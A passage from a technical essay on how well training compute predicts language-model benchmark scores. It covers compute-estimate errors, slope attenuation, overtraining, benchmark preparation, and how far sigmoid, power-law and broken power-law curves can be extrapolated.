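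All three scored between 33% and 36%, while Llama 3.1-70B scored 45% with a lower compute figure. Epoch AI may have overestimated their compute, or their developers may have used it less efficiently. Dropping them because they sit far from the line would be choosing data to suit the curve. A rule set in advance, such as excluding every model whose compute is too uncertain, is safer.

Epoch AI's confidence ratings make such a rule possible. The 90% range is a factor of 3 in either direction for "Confident" estimates, 10 for "Likely" ones and 31 for "Speculative" ones, which include the estimate for GPT-4. Stated ranges were narrower in 2022, when *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* described most of its figures as probably accurate within a factor of about two.

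If a score rises 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a threefold error in the compute figure moves the prediction by 12 × log₁₀ 3, or about 6 points. A tenfold error moves it by 12 points and a 31-fold error by 18. In a test on held-out models, these errors count against the curve. In the previous section's worked example, the line rose 15 points per tenfold increase and predicted 90% for a model that scored 80%. If that model used a third of the compute on record, the line would have predicted 83% with the correct figure, and its R squared against the last score would be 0.97 instead of 0.80. If the model used three times the compute on record, the prediction would have been 97% and the R squared 0.44.

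Some compute figures are unusable here because they were estimated from benchmark scores. When a company discloses very little about a model, Epoch AI sometimes fits curves of score against compute for other models, then reads off the compute that corresponds to that model's scores. A model with such a figure sits close to the curve by construction, which inflates R squared. Epoch AI labels these estimates in its database and advises analysts to exclude them from any study of compute and scores.

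An error that multiplies every model's compute figure by the same factor does not affect the predictions. If every figure were double its true value, all the points would shift by the same distance on a log axis, and the fit would be just as good. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) applies this reasoning to the experiments that precede a final training run, which compute estimates usually omit. Omitting them causes no bias if they take a constant fraction of the total, but adds noise if the fraction varies.

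Errors in compute figures distort the slope when they are confined to one group of models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports McCandlish as saying that people often overestimate Anthropic's training compute. Inflated figures for the strongest closed models would move their points to the right on the chart and make the slope too shallow.

### Random error flattens the slope

Random errors in compute also make the slope too shallow, even if they average out to zero. They spread the points sideways without changing the scores, so the same rise in scores appears to take a larger increase in compute. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, gives the size of the effect for a straight line:

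$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + (\sigma_x / \sigma_{\text{range}})^2}$$

Here σₓ is the standard deviation of the errors, σ_range is the standard deviation of the true values, and λ is the fraction of the true slope that an ordinary fit recovers on average. Both standard deviations are in orders of magnitude if the horizontal axis is the logarithm of compute. Errors a tenth as large as the true spread make the slope about 1% too shallow, and errors as large as the spread halve it. When the errors are much larger than the spread, the slope approaches zero and the compute-based forecast approaches the flat mean.

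In-sample R squared shrinks by the same factor. The variance a line explains is its squared slope times the variance of recorded compute. Errors multiply the slope by λ and the variance of recorded compute by 1/λ, so the explained variance is λ times what exact figures would give.

The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's three ratings, treating every model in a set as equally uncertain. The narrow set has a standard deviation of 0.6 orders of magnitude, like the fifteen GPQA Diamond models above. The wide set has 0.95, which is roughly the spread among the 809 models studied by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*

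| Rating | Standard deviation of the error (orders of magnitude) | λ, narrow set | λ, wide set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (3×) | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Likely (10×) | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Speculative (31×) | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

If exact compute figures would give an R squared of 0.9 in the narrow set, "Likely" figures would reduce it to about 0.44. The reduction is smaller when the models span a wide range of compute, but adding more models with the same spread and errors doesn't help, because λ doesn't depend on sample size.

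Errors in the scores, by contrast, add scatter and so lower R squared, but on average they leave the slope of a fitted straight line unchanged. The scores of the fifteen GPQA Diamond models have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points and measurement noise of about 2.5 points. That noise alone would keep R squared below roughly 0.9.

For new models from the same range, with equally uncertain compute, the flattened line is still the best straight line for prediction because it allows for errors in their compute figures too. It does worse in extrapolation. Suppose scores really rise 12 points per order of magnitude of compute, but the fitted slope is 81% of that. If a model's compute is accurately known and is two orders of magnitude above the average in the data, the prediction will be about 4.5 points too low.

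Analysts who know how large the errors are can correct for them. For correlations, *Measured or Real?* (2026) recommends the cautious approach of checking that both measurements are clearly more than noise, then dividing by the upper confidence bounds of their reliabilities. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that is real, which for compute is λ. The result estimates how closely scores follow exact compute. Analysts should not correct an out-of-sample R squared this way, because a forecaster who has only inexact figures won't get that accuracy.

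### Overtrained models

Two models with the same training compute can have different losses, because loss also depends on how the developer divided the compute between parameters and text. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives the usual recommendation as 20 tokens per parameter, based on 2022 work by Hoffmann and colleagues. Many developers overtrain, or use far more text than this, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Llama 2-70B had about 29 tokens per parameter and Llama 3-8B had about 1,900.

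*Power Lines* (2025) shows that many combinations of model size and training data reach the same loss, from 150 million parameters with 600 tokens per parameter to 2.1 billion parameters with 2 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND formula, the small model takes 8.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the large one 5.3 × 10¹⁹. The fitted exponents imply that a model near the optimum, at about 20 tokens per parameter, would need about 3.6 × 10¹⁹.

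The adjustment for overtraining replaces a model's actual compute with the amount an optimally trained model would need to reach the same loss. The forecaster puts the model's parameter and token counts into a loss law like the one in the background section, then finds the combination that gives the same loss with the least compute. For the 150-million-parameter model, this cuts the compute figure by more than half.

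Within a family of models that share a training recipe, accounting for how compute is split between parameters and tokens should improve the fit. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) compared predictions of a model's loss on benchmark tasks using parameters and tokens separately with predictions using only FLOP. FLOP alone generally gave larger errors, except on two sets of science questions, ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy.

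When the data span developers and years, the adjustment can lower R squared. The most overtrained models tend to be recent, and recent models already score higher than their compute suggests. Llama 3-8B and Llama 2-70B took similar amounts of compute, and *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found that they perform about equally well. With the *Power Lines* exponents, the adjustment cuts Llama 3-8B's compute to about a third and leaves Llama 2-70B's almost unchanged. This calculation is rough because the exponents come from models with at most 2.1 billion parameters. But the adjustment moves two models with similar scores about half an order of magnitude apart in compute, which adds scatter to the chart.

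### Compute outside pretraining

Much of what improves a model happens after pretraining, and the compute figure often doesn't include it. Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-70B have the same recorded compute but scored 38% and 45% on GPQA Diamond, a difference that no curve based on that figure can explain. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 58% between its February and September 2024 versions, about as much as Denain's trend would predict from a tenfold increase in compute.

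Reinforcement learning is one such omission. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* cites a statement by OpenAI that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. If the two share a similar pretrained model, their pretraining compute would be similar despite their different scores. Including reinforcement learning compute would separate them, but only a few companies disclose it. Mixing definitions of compute causes further errors. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models includes reinforcement learning. That limit therefore isn't comparable with pretraining-only figures for other companies.

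When a small model is distilled, meaning trained to imitate a larger one, its compute figure may or may not include the larger model's training. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Flash's 2024 versions scored between 41% and 50% on GPQA Diamond. Counting only Flash's own training would make it look unusually efficient, while adding Pro's would give Flash more compute than Pro. Epoch AI notes that Flash implicitly includes Pro's compute and leaves Flash's compute figure blank.

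Reasoning models such as o1 also use extra computing power to work through a problem before they answer. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of these models because they had no data on that extra computing power. This makes the remaining models easier to compare, but the fitted trend doesn't describe the type of model that now leads most benchmarks.

### Chance, ceilings and prompts

Raw scores often need rescaling before they are comparable. If g is the score expected from guessing and m is the highest achievable score, the rescaled score is

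$$s' = \frac{s - g}{m - g}$$

Rescaling scores so that guessing counts as zero lowers Llama 3.1-405B's GPQA Diamond score from 51% to 35%. The maximum score can also be below 100%, because some questions have wrong answers in the key. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the error rate at 43% for the three easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That leaves a maximum of 57%, so a model with a raw score of 50% has 88% of the available marks. A forecaster who assumes a maximum of 100% will expect gains that can't happen.

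On a single benchmark, this rescaling doesn't change the R squared of a straight line, because it stretches the scores and the errors equally. It matters for curves with a fixed floor and ceiling, and for log-odds, which are defined only for rescaled scores between zero and one. Mistral 7B scored 14% on GPQA Diamond and DeepSeek LLM 67B scored 21%, both below the 25% expected from guessing, so their rescaled scores are negative. An analyst using log-odds has to drop such models or give them a small positive score, and either choice affects the lower end of the curve.

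Scores also depend on how models are tested. Ho and colleagues say the scores they collected from outside sources generally weren't produced with the same scaffold (the prompts and software around a model) for every model. Epoch AI also takes each model's best result across settings such as the amount of thinking allowed. The best of several noisy results is biased upwards, and the bias grows with the number of results. If evaluators try more settings on newer models, the trend will look steeper than it is. *Measured or Real?* recommends comparing models only on a shared set of prompt settings.

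### Training on the test task

Developers can also prepare models for a type of question without showing them the test, for example by including question-and-answer text in pretraining or choosing training data according to benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task and regard it as legitimate, unlike training on leaked test questions. It still affects a compute trend because the amount of preparation differs between models and developers mostly don't disclose it.

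They tested 56 base models, which are models straight from pretraining, on the general-knowledge test MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. For each test, the researchers fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the score expected from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log compute reaches cₑ, then rises at rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

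The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' advantage shrank to about half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant. To check that this kind of preparation could cause the original gap, they fine-tuned only some copies of the older models. The tuned copies scored 9 and 22 points higher than the untuned ones, and further tuning of both groups removed these gaps.

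Question format seems to matter more than knowledge. On the ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag tests, newer models had no significant advantage when the researchers used whichever answer the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When they listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag.

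Fine-tuning on practice examples also made scores follow compute more closely. Among the older models, a straight-line fit of MMLU accuracy to log compute had an in-sample R squared of 0.63 before fine-tuning and 0.95 after 64,000 examples. On GSM8K, R squared rose from 0.52 to 0.86 with 320,000 examples. So some of the scatter in ordinary plots of scores against compute comes from differences in how models were prepared for the benchmarks.

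These results complicate Denain's explanation that newer models do better at equal compute because of algorithmic progress. On the full GPQA benchmark, fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead from 1.4 points to 0.2. But on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, the lead fell only from 3.6 points to 2.4 and remained significant. The researchers suspect that their practice material suited MMLU-Pro less well because it was mostly four-option questions. When they cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant.

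The adjustment has limited use in forecasting. Outsiders usually can't fine-tune the leading closed models, and published scores reflect whatever preparation developers choose to do. A curve fitted to adjusted scores may have a much higher R squared and still predict the next published score badly.

### All models, major developers or the frontier

The last two rows of the opening table show how much the choice of models matters. Meta's five models share a developer and broadly similar methods, so compute accounts for most of the differences between them. The five frontier models get a high R squared partly because each was selected for scoring higher than every model with less compute, which means their scores must rise with compute. Selecting models this way also leaks information into a forecast, because nobody knows in advance which later models will set records.

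Small samples also make a high R squared easier to get. Ho and colleagues used benchmark scores to predict the length of tasks that models can complete. FrontierMath alone gave an R squared of 0.97, against 0.85 for their index of many benchmarks, but they warn that the higher value might be because only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a measured task length.

Mertens and colleagues provide the best evidence on how the population changes the result. They collected MMLU-Pro scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted

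$$\ln\left(\frac{y_i}{1-y_i}\right) = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

The left side is the log-odds of model i's score y, corrected for guessing, and c is the model's training compute. The term δ is progress shared by all developers in a period, ν is a developer's own advantage, and ε is the remainder for the individual model. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score from 10% to about 20%, or from 50% to 69%.

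| Sample | Models | Log-odds per tenfold increase in compute | In-sample R squared of the whole equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Ten major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Major developers, lower half by compute | 61 | 1.10 | 0.68 |
| Major developers, upper half by compute | 61 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

A Shapley decomposition estimates compute's share of R squared by adding the factors in every possible order and averaging how much each one contributes. Compute explains 32% of the variation across all models and about 45% among the major developers. The figure for all models is low partly because hundreds of them are variants that share a base model and so have the same compute figure, which can't explain the differences in their scores.

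The slope for the larger half of the major developers' models is less than half the slope for the smaller half. A forecaster who fits all the models together could therefore overestimate how much the next large model will gain. Part of the difference may come from errors in the compute figures, since those for the large closed models are outside estimates and the range of compute within each half is narrower than across all the models.

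Models from the same developer also vary a lot in how efficiently they use compute. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile. That is a gap of about 1.3 in log-odds, so two models with the same compute could score 35% and 65%.

Mertens and colleagues' most prominent number is the 80–90% of frontier performance they attribute to compute. For a single top model, they add up the parts of its log-odds that the equation assigns to each factor and calculate compute's share of the total, which is 77% for Llama 2-70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. This share isn't an R squared, because it doesn't measure how much of the variation between frontier models compute explains.

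The result also depends heavily on the compute estimates for individual models. The paper uses 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5, more than four times the highest figure in Our World in Data for any model. Log-odds rose by 2.5 between Llama 2-70B and GPT-4.5. The equation's terms for this change include a gain of 2.9 from compute and a penalty of 1.3 because GPT-4.5 used compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models. An overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute would produce the same pattern. If the estimate were ten times too high and the slope stayed the same, the gain from compute would fall to 2.1 and the penalty to 0.5.

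Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates and still found that compute was the main source of progress at the frontier. Without those estimates, the top model is DeepSeek-V3, with 10^25.8 FLOP. That figure matches the 6ND formula if N includes all 671 billion parameters. Counting only the 37 billion active for each token, as Epoch AI does, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, one-eighteenth as much.

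None of these values measures out-of-sample accuracy, because Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation to all the models at once. Its period terms come from the scores of models released in each period, so a forecaster in 2023 would have had no term for 2025 and would have had to guess how much progress developers would make.

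## Choosing a curve and how far it can be extended

Several common curves fit past benchmark scores almost equally well but diverge when extended, and the data often can't show which one is right. The best evidence on how far a curve can be extended comes from experiments in which one team trains every model the same way, so that compute is the main thing that varies.

### The main curve forms

The simplest choice is a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

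$$S = a + b \log_{10} C$$

S is the score and C is training compute. The line has two parameters, and b is the gain in points per tenfold increase in compute. The line can rise above 100% for large models and fall below the guessing rate for small ones.

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that flattens near a floor and a ceiling:

$$S = g + \frac{m - g}{1 + e^{-k(\log_{10} C - x_0)}}$$

Here g is the floor, m the ceiling, x₀ the midpoint on the log-compute axis and k the steepness. Fixing the floor at the guessing rate and the ceiling at 100% leaves two parameters to fit, and estimating the floor and ceiling as well makes four. Far beyond the data, the curve levels off at m, and each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining gap to m.

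A team at Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, proposed a power law for the logarithm of accuracy:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. The curve has two parameters, A and α, and Q approaches 1 as compute grows. On a log-compute axis it is also S-shaped, but it is steepest at 37% of the range instead of 50%. The team rejected a power law for accuracy because it bends downwards everywhere, whereas scores on some of their benchmarks accelerated before slowing down. Adding a constant E to the right-hand side gives a third parameter and lowers the ceiling from 1 to e^(−E).

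The broken power law, which Caballero and colleagues introduced in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2023), lets the trend change partway. With one break it has six parameters:

$$Q = a + \frac{b}{C^{c_0}\,W^{c_1 f_1}}, \qquad W = 1 + (C/d_1)^{1/f_1}$$

The second term changes as a power of compute, with exponent −c₀ well below the compute level d₁ and −(c₀ + c₁) well above it. The larger f₁ is, the more gradual the change between the two. Each additional break adds three parameters. The formula has no built-in floor or ceiling, so its behaviour at high compute depends entirely on the fitted values. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to all their runs, the curve for the school mathematics test GSM8K levelled off at 152%, and the curve for LBPP, a coding benchmark, rose without limit.

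A two-step fit goes from compute to loss and then from loss to score. In the version used in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, the first step is the loss law from the background section, applied to how badly a model predicts the text of a benchmark's correct answers. The second step is a sigmoid in that loss, L:

$$S = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

The two steps together have nine fitted parameters. Loss cannot fall below the loss law's constant E, so the predicted score levels off at the sigmoid's value at E, which may be well below 100%.

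Any curve that uses compute alone also assumes a particular way of dividing it between parameters and training tokens. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, derive the effect of this split when −ln Q has one term that falls as a power law in parameters, with exponent β, and another that falls as a power law in tokens, with exponent γ. If developers choose the best split at every scale, the exponent on compute is βγ/(β + γ). If they keep a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, it eventually drops to half the smaller of β and γ. For PIQA, a test of physical common sense, Krajewski and colleagues' values of β and γ are 0.47 and 0.19. A tenfold increase in compute would therefore cut the part of −ln Q that depends on compute by 27% with the best split but by only 20% at a fixed ratio. A curve fitted to models trained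 with the best split will be slightly wrong for models trained at a fixed ratio, and vice versa.

### Four curves through the same points

The worked example from the section on out-of-sample R squared shows how quickly curves that fit the same scores well can diverge. Three earlier models scored 30, 45 and 60, and two later ones scored 72 and 80. The scores in the table are taken as already rescaled so that guessing scores zero. The table extends four curves fitted to the first three scores.

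| Training compute (FLOP) | Actual score | Straight line | Sigmoid, ceiling 100 | Sigmoid, ceiling 80 | Power law for log accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 30 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| 10²³ | 45 | 45.0 | 44.7 | 45.6 | 45.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 60 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| 10²⁵ (later) | 72 | 75.0 | 73.9 | 69.5 | 71.6 |
| 10²⁶ (later) | 80 | 90.0 | 84.1 | 74.9 | 80.4 |
| 10²⁷ | – | 105.0 | 90.8 | 77.7 | 86.8 |

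All four curves come within 0.6 points of every early score, and each has an in-sample R squared of at least 0.999. One order of magnitude further on, their predictions differ by up to 5.5 points. At two orders of magnitude they differ by up to 15 points, and at three the straight line predicts an impossible score.

Measured against the training mean, every curve has an out-of-sample R squared between 0.94 and 1.00 on the two later models, so a comparison with a flat mean barely separates the curves. Measured against the test mean, R squared ranges from −2.41 for the straight line to 0.99 for the power law. The power law does well here only because of the scores chosen for this invented data. If the later models had scored 75 and 90, the straight line would have predicted them exactly. With three points and two parameters, a forecaster has no statistical grounds for preferring one of these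 curves.

### Estimating a ceiling

The choice between ceilings of 80 and 100 is especially hard to make from early scores. With the floor at zero and scores still far below the ceiling, the sigmoid is approximately

$$S \approx \left(m\,e^{-k x_0}\right) e^{k \log_{10} C}$$

In the early part of the curve, the ceiling m appears only multiplied by a term that depends on the midpoint x₀, so doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint right far enough to compensate leaves that part unchanged. The data start to separate the two curves only when growth slows, which for a sigmoid with its floor at zero happens after it reaches half its ceiling.

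Suppose three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, score 1.0, 2.9 and 8.3 after rescaling. Sigmoids with ceilings of 100 and 50 both pass within 0.1 points of all three scores. For the next three tenfold increases in compute, the first sigmoid predicts 21, 45 and 71, while the second predicts 19, 33 and 43. Ordinary measurement noise would hide the two-point difference at the first step.

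Krajewski and colleagues tried to estimate ceilings by adding the constant E to their power law. The best-fitting ceiling stayed at 100% on seven of twelve benchmarks. They considered the estimates meaningful for PIQA (90%), HellaSwag (91%) and LAMBADA (95%), where scores were fairly high. They thought the estimates for Winogrande (78%) and WebQS (51%) were unlikely to be right because the models were still far from a perfect score.

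Accurate short-range forecasts don't validate a curve's ceiling. On WebQS, a set of factual questions, the larger models scored about 22%. The power law with a 51% ceiling and a broken power law both predicted their scores to within 0.3 points on average, but the broken power law levels off at 33% when fitted to all the runs. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it levels off at 59%, but a model in the ladder study later in this section scored 63.8%. That model was trained on different data.

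A forecaster can sometimes estimate the ceiling independently of the trend by checking how many questions have wrong or ambiguous reference answers. Krajewski and colleagues recommend comparing any fitted ceiling with this estimate. Without such a check, the ceiling is an assumption, even when it doesn't look like one. The ladder study, for example, added an artificial data point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to stop the sigmoid fit from failing on noisy tasks.

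### Breaks beyond the data

Caballero and colleagues' formula also shows why points before a break cannot reveal it. When C is much smaller than d₁, W is almost exactly 1 and the formula reduces to a + bC^(−c₀), which does not contain the break's location, its sharpness or the new slope. The data are then equally consistent with a break just ahead, a break much later or no break at all.

How close the data must come to the break to reveal it depends on how sudden the break is. Suppose the break is at 10²⁵ FLOP and the largest model in the data used 10²⁴. With f₁ = 0.1, a sharp break, W differs from 1 by one part in ten billion. With f₁ = 1, W is 1.1. If c₁ is 0.2, that changes the distance between the score and its limit by about 2%, which is less than one point for a model 40 points from the limit. GPQA Diamond scores have measurement noise of two or three points, so the forecaster would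 not detect the break in either case.

Adding parameters to the formula doesn't solve this problem. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted such a formula to all their runs, the estimated break lay beyond the largest run on all twelve benchmarks. The largest run used 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, and the estimated breaks ranged from 4.6 × 10²² to 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The fitted transitions are gradual enough to affect scores within the data, so the formula described a slow bend there rather than an observed change of trend.

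Extra flexibility can also make extrapolation worse. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) compared curve forms on pretraining loss from five published sets of language models, holding out about the top 10% of runs by compute. A broken power law with two breaks had a larger error than the ordinary loss law in parameters and tokens on all five sets. The difference was negligible on one set (0.095 against 0.093 in log loss) but large on another (0.104 against 0.022). The comparison is a little unfair to the broken power law because Bryant and Liu fitted it to a single combined variable, while the ordinary law could treat parameters and tokens separately. It also covers only loss, not benchmark scores.

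A successful test on held-out models shows that no large break occurred within the tested range, but it can't rule one out at the next order of magnitude of compute.

### Extrapolating less than one order of magnitude

Krajewski and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of curve forms on benchmark scores. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on a fixed mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. For the main test, they used about 20 training tokens per parameter. They fitted each curve to runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger, which extended a trend covering 3.3 orders of magnitude by another 0.8.

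The table gives mean absolute errors on the held-out runs, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Power law | Power law with fitted ceiling | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1.86 | 1.43 | 5.55 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.55 |
| SciQ | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| PIQA | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| HellaSwag | 2.98 | 0.79 | 1.73 |
| Winogrande | 1.19 | 1.22 | 3.63 |
| WebQS | 1.66 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
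| TriviaQA | 2.59 | 2.90 | 4.24 |
| LAMBADA | 2.58 | 1.70 | 0.43 |
| GSM8K | 5.59 | 6.35 | 8.07 |
| HumanEval | 1.71 | 1.25 | 2.93 |
| LBPP | 1.54 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Average | 2.03 | 1.50 | 2.54 |

Every form has an average error below 3 points, so over this distance benchmark scores are quite predictable when the recipe doesn't change. The ranking of the forms is much less certain. The two-parameter power law has a lower average error than the broken power law, but each is more accurate on six benchmarks, and ARC-Easy and GSM8K account for the whole difference between the averages.

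The fitting procedure matters about as much. On the seven benchmarks where the fitted ceiling stayed at 100%, the first two columns describe the same curve, but their errors differ by up to 0.84 points because the team used a different method to fit the parameters. That is more than the 0.51-point average gap between the power law and the broken power law. The power law's stronger advantage is robustness. When the team varied the compute cutoff between fitted and held-out runs, the power law's errors stayed fairly low on most benchmarks, while the broken power law's errors often fluctuated.

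Krajewski and colleagues also tested two-step fits, which predict the loss and then use it to predict the score. The average error was 4.4 points with a straight line as the second step and 4.7 with a sigmoid, compared with 1.5 for a power law fitted directly and 2.0 for a broken power law fitted directly. They describe these as averages over all benchmarks, but the figures for the two direct fits match the average of only the first five rows of the table. They attribute the larger errors of the two-step fits to compounding, since an error in the predicted loss carries through to the predicted score.

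The R squared values in the same comparison are all in-sample. The broken power law fit past runs better than the simple power law (0.993 against 0.986) but made worse forecasts. Calculating an out-of-sample R squared would require the score and forecast for every held-out run, plus the scores of the runs used in the fit. Apple has released its evaluation results and fitting code, so an outsider could do this. R squared measured against the training mean would probably be high on most benchmarks, so a comparison with the best earlier run would be more informative.

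The simple power law uses only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. It therefore can't forecast when models will first succeed on a benchmark that all existing models fail.

### A limit of about two orders of magnitude

Schaeffer and colleagues tested longer extrapolations directly. They studied generative evaluations, in which a model has to write out a solution instead of choosing from a list. Their measure was pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. For each k they fitted

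$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k) = E_0 + \frac{C_0}{C^{\alpha}}$$

This is the three-parameter power law for log accuracy with a constant added. The team used Pythia, an open family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and included copies saved partway through training. They chose Pythia because it was the only public family they knew of that covered enough sizes, training lengths and orders of magnitude of compute. To keep costs down, they used 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems.

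Their back-test repeatedly forecasts the same target, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens with about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. They set a compute cap, fitted the curve to every model at or below it, extended the curve to the target and recorded the relative error in −ln(pass@k). They repeated this with higher caps and plotted the error against the distance between the largest fitted model and the target.

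On GSM8K, with one attempt or 100, errors fell as the cap rose and levelled off at around 10% once the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target. With 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models within about 1.5 orders of magnitude. With lower caps, errors were larger and the fitted parameters were unreliable.

The practical size of a 10% error in −ln(pass@k) depends on the true pass rate. If the true rate is 50%, the forecast would be about 47% or 54%. If it is 5%, the forecast would be 3.7% or 6.7%, which is close in percentage points but wrong by a quarter or more of the true rate. With 10,000 attempts, the relative error levelled off only somewhere below 100%, but this is a small error in the pass rate itself, because pass rates on GSM8K are then close to 100% and −ln(pass@k) is tiny. For example, doubling −ln(pass@k) lowers a pass rate of 95% only to 90%.

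Using parameters and tokens separately fit the existing models more closely but did not significantly improve forecasts of the target. Another method predicted pass rates from the probability that a model assigns to the benchmark's own worked solutions. On GSM8K, the parameters of that curve were stable even when the fit used only models about five orders of magnitude below the target, but the forecasts were no better overall. To use this method before training a model, a developer would also have to forecast that probability.

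If compute keeps growing about 4.3-fold a year, as it has for notable models since 2010, it will grow by two orders of magnitude in roughly three years. That horizon is useful for planning, but this estimate of the limit comes from one family of models and one target. On MATH, some fitted parameters were more stable than on GSM8K and others were less stable.

With only one held-out score, R squared against the test mean is undefined, because the test mean equals that score and the denominator is zero. An out-of-sample R squared against the training mean can be calculated, but this requires the pass rates of all the fitted models as well as the forecast and actual pass rates for the target.

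### Earlier tests over longer distances

The two-step approach dates from work that researchers first circulated in 2024. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets. Their main interest was overtraining, and they tested up to 640 tokens per parameter. They fitted a loss law and then related loss to the average error rate on 17 tasks:

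$$\text{Err} = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

Experiments using 300 times less compute than the target run predicted its loss to within 0.7%. Predicting benchmark scores took more compute, only 20 times less than the target run. Those experiments predicted the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.05% of its value. The same method was off by 0.14% and 2.94% on the other two datasets, and by 3.6% for an overtrained model, so the 0.05% was partly luck.

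Gadre and colleagues also removed the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, from the fit between loss and error rate, and the forecast error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. By the 6ND formula, removing it widened the compute gap between the largest fitted run and the target from about 24-fold to about 280-fold (1.4 to 2.4 orders of magnitude). The jump in error agrees well with the limit that Schaeffer and colleagues later found, although both results rest on a single large model.

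Individual tasks were far harder to predict than the average across tasks. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions, the predicted error rate was off by 26% in relative terms on one dataset and by about 80% on the other two.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* tried to forecast performance on individual tasks using about 1% of the targets' compute. It used 16 small "ladder" models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four amounts of training text for each size. The targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. They took about 80 and 200 times as much compute, respectively, as the largest ladder run, so this is a much longer extrapolation than Apple's.

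| Task | 7B predicted | 7B actual | 13B predicted | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |

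The mean absolute error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger one. The forecasts were within about 2 points on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, and the average error on the other four tasks was 6.9 points. These figures make the method look slightly better than it is, because the team left out two tasks on which the ladder models' scores did not rise steadily with scale.

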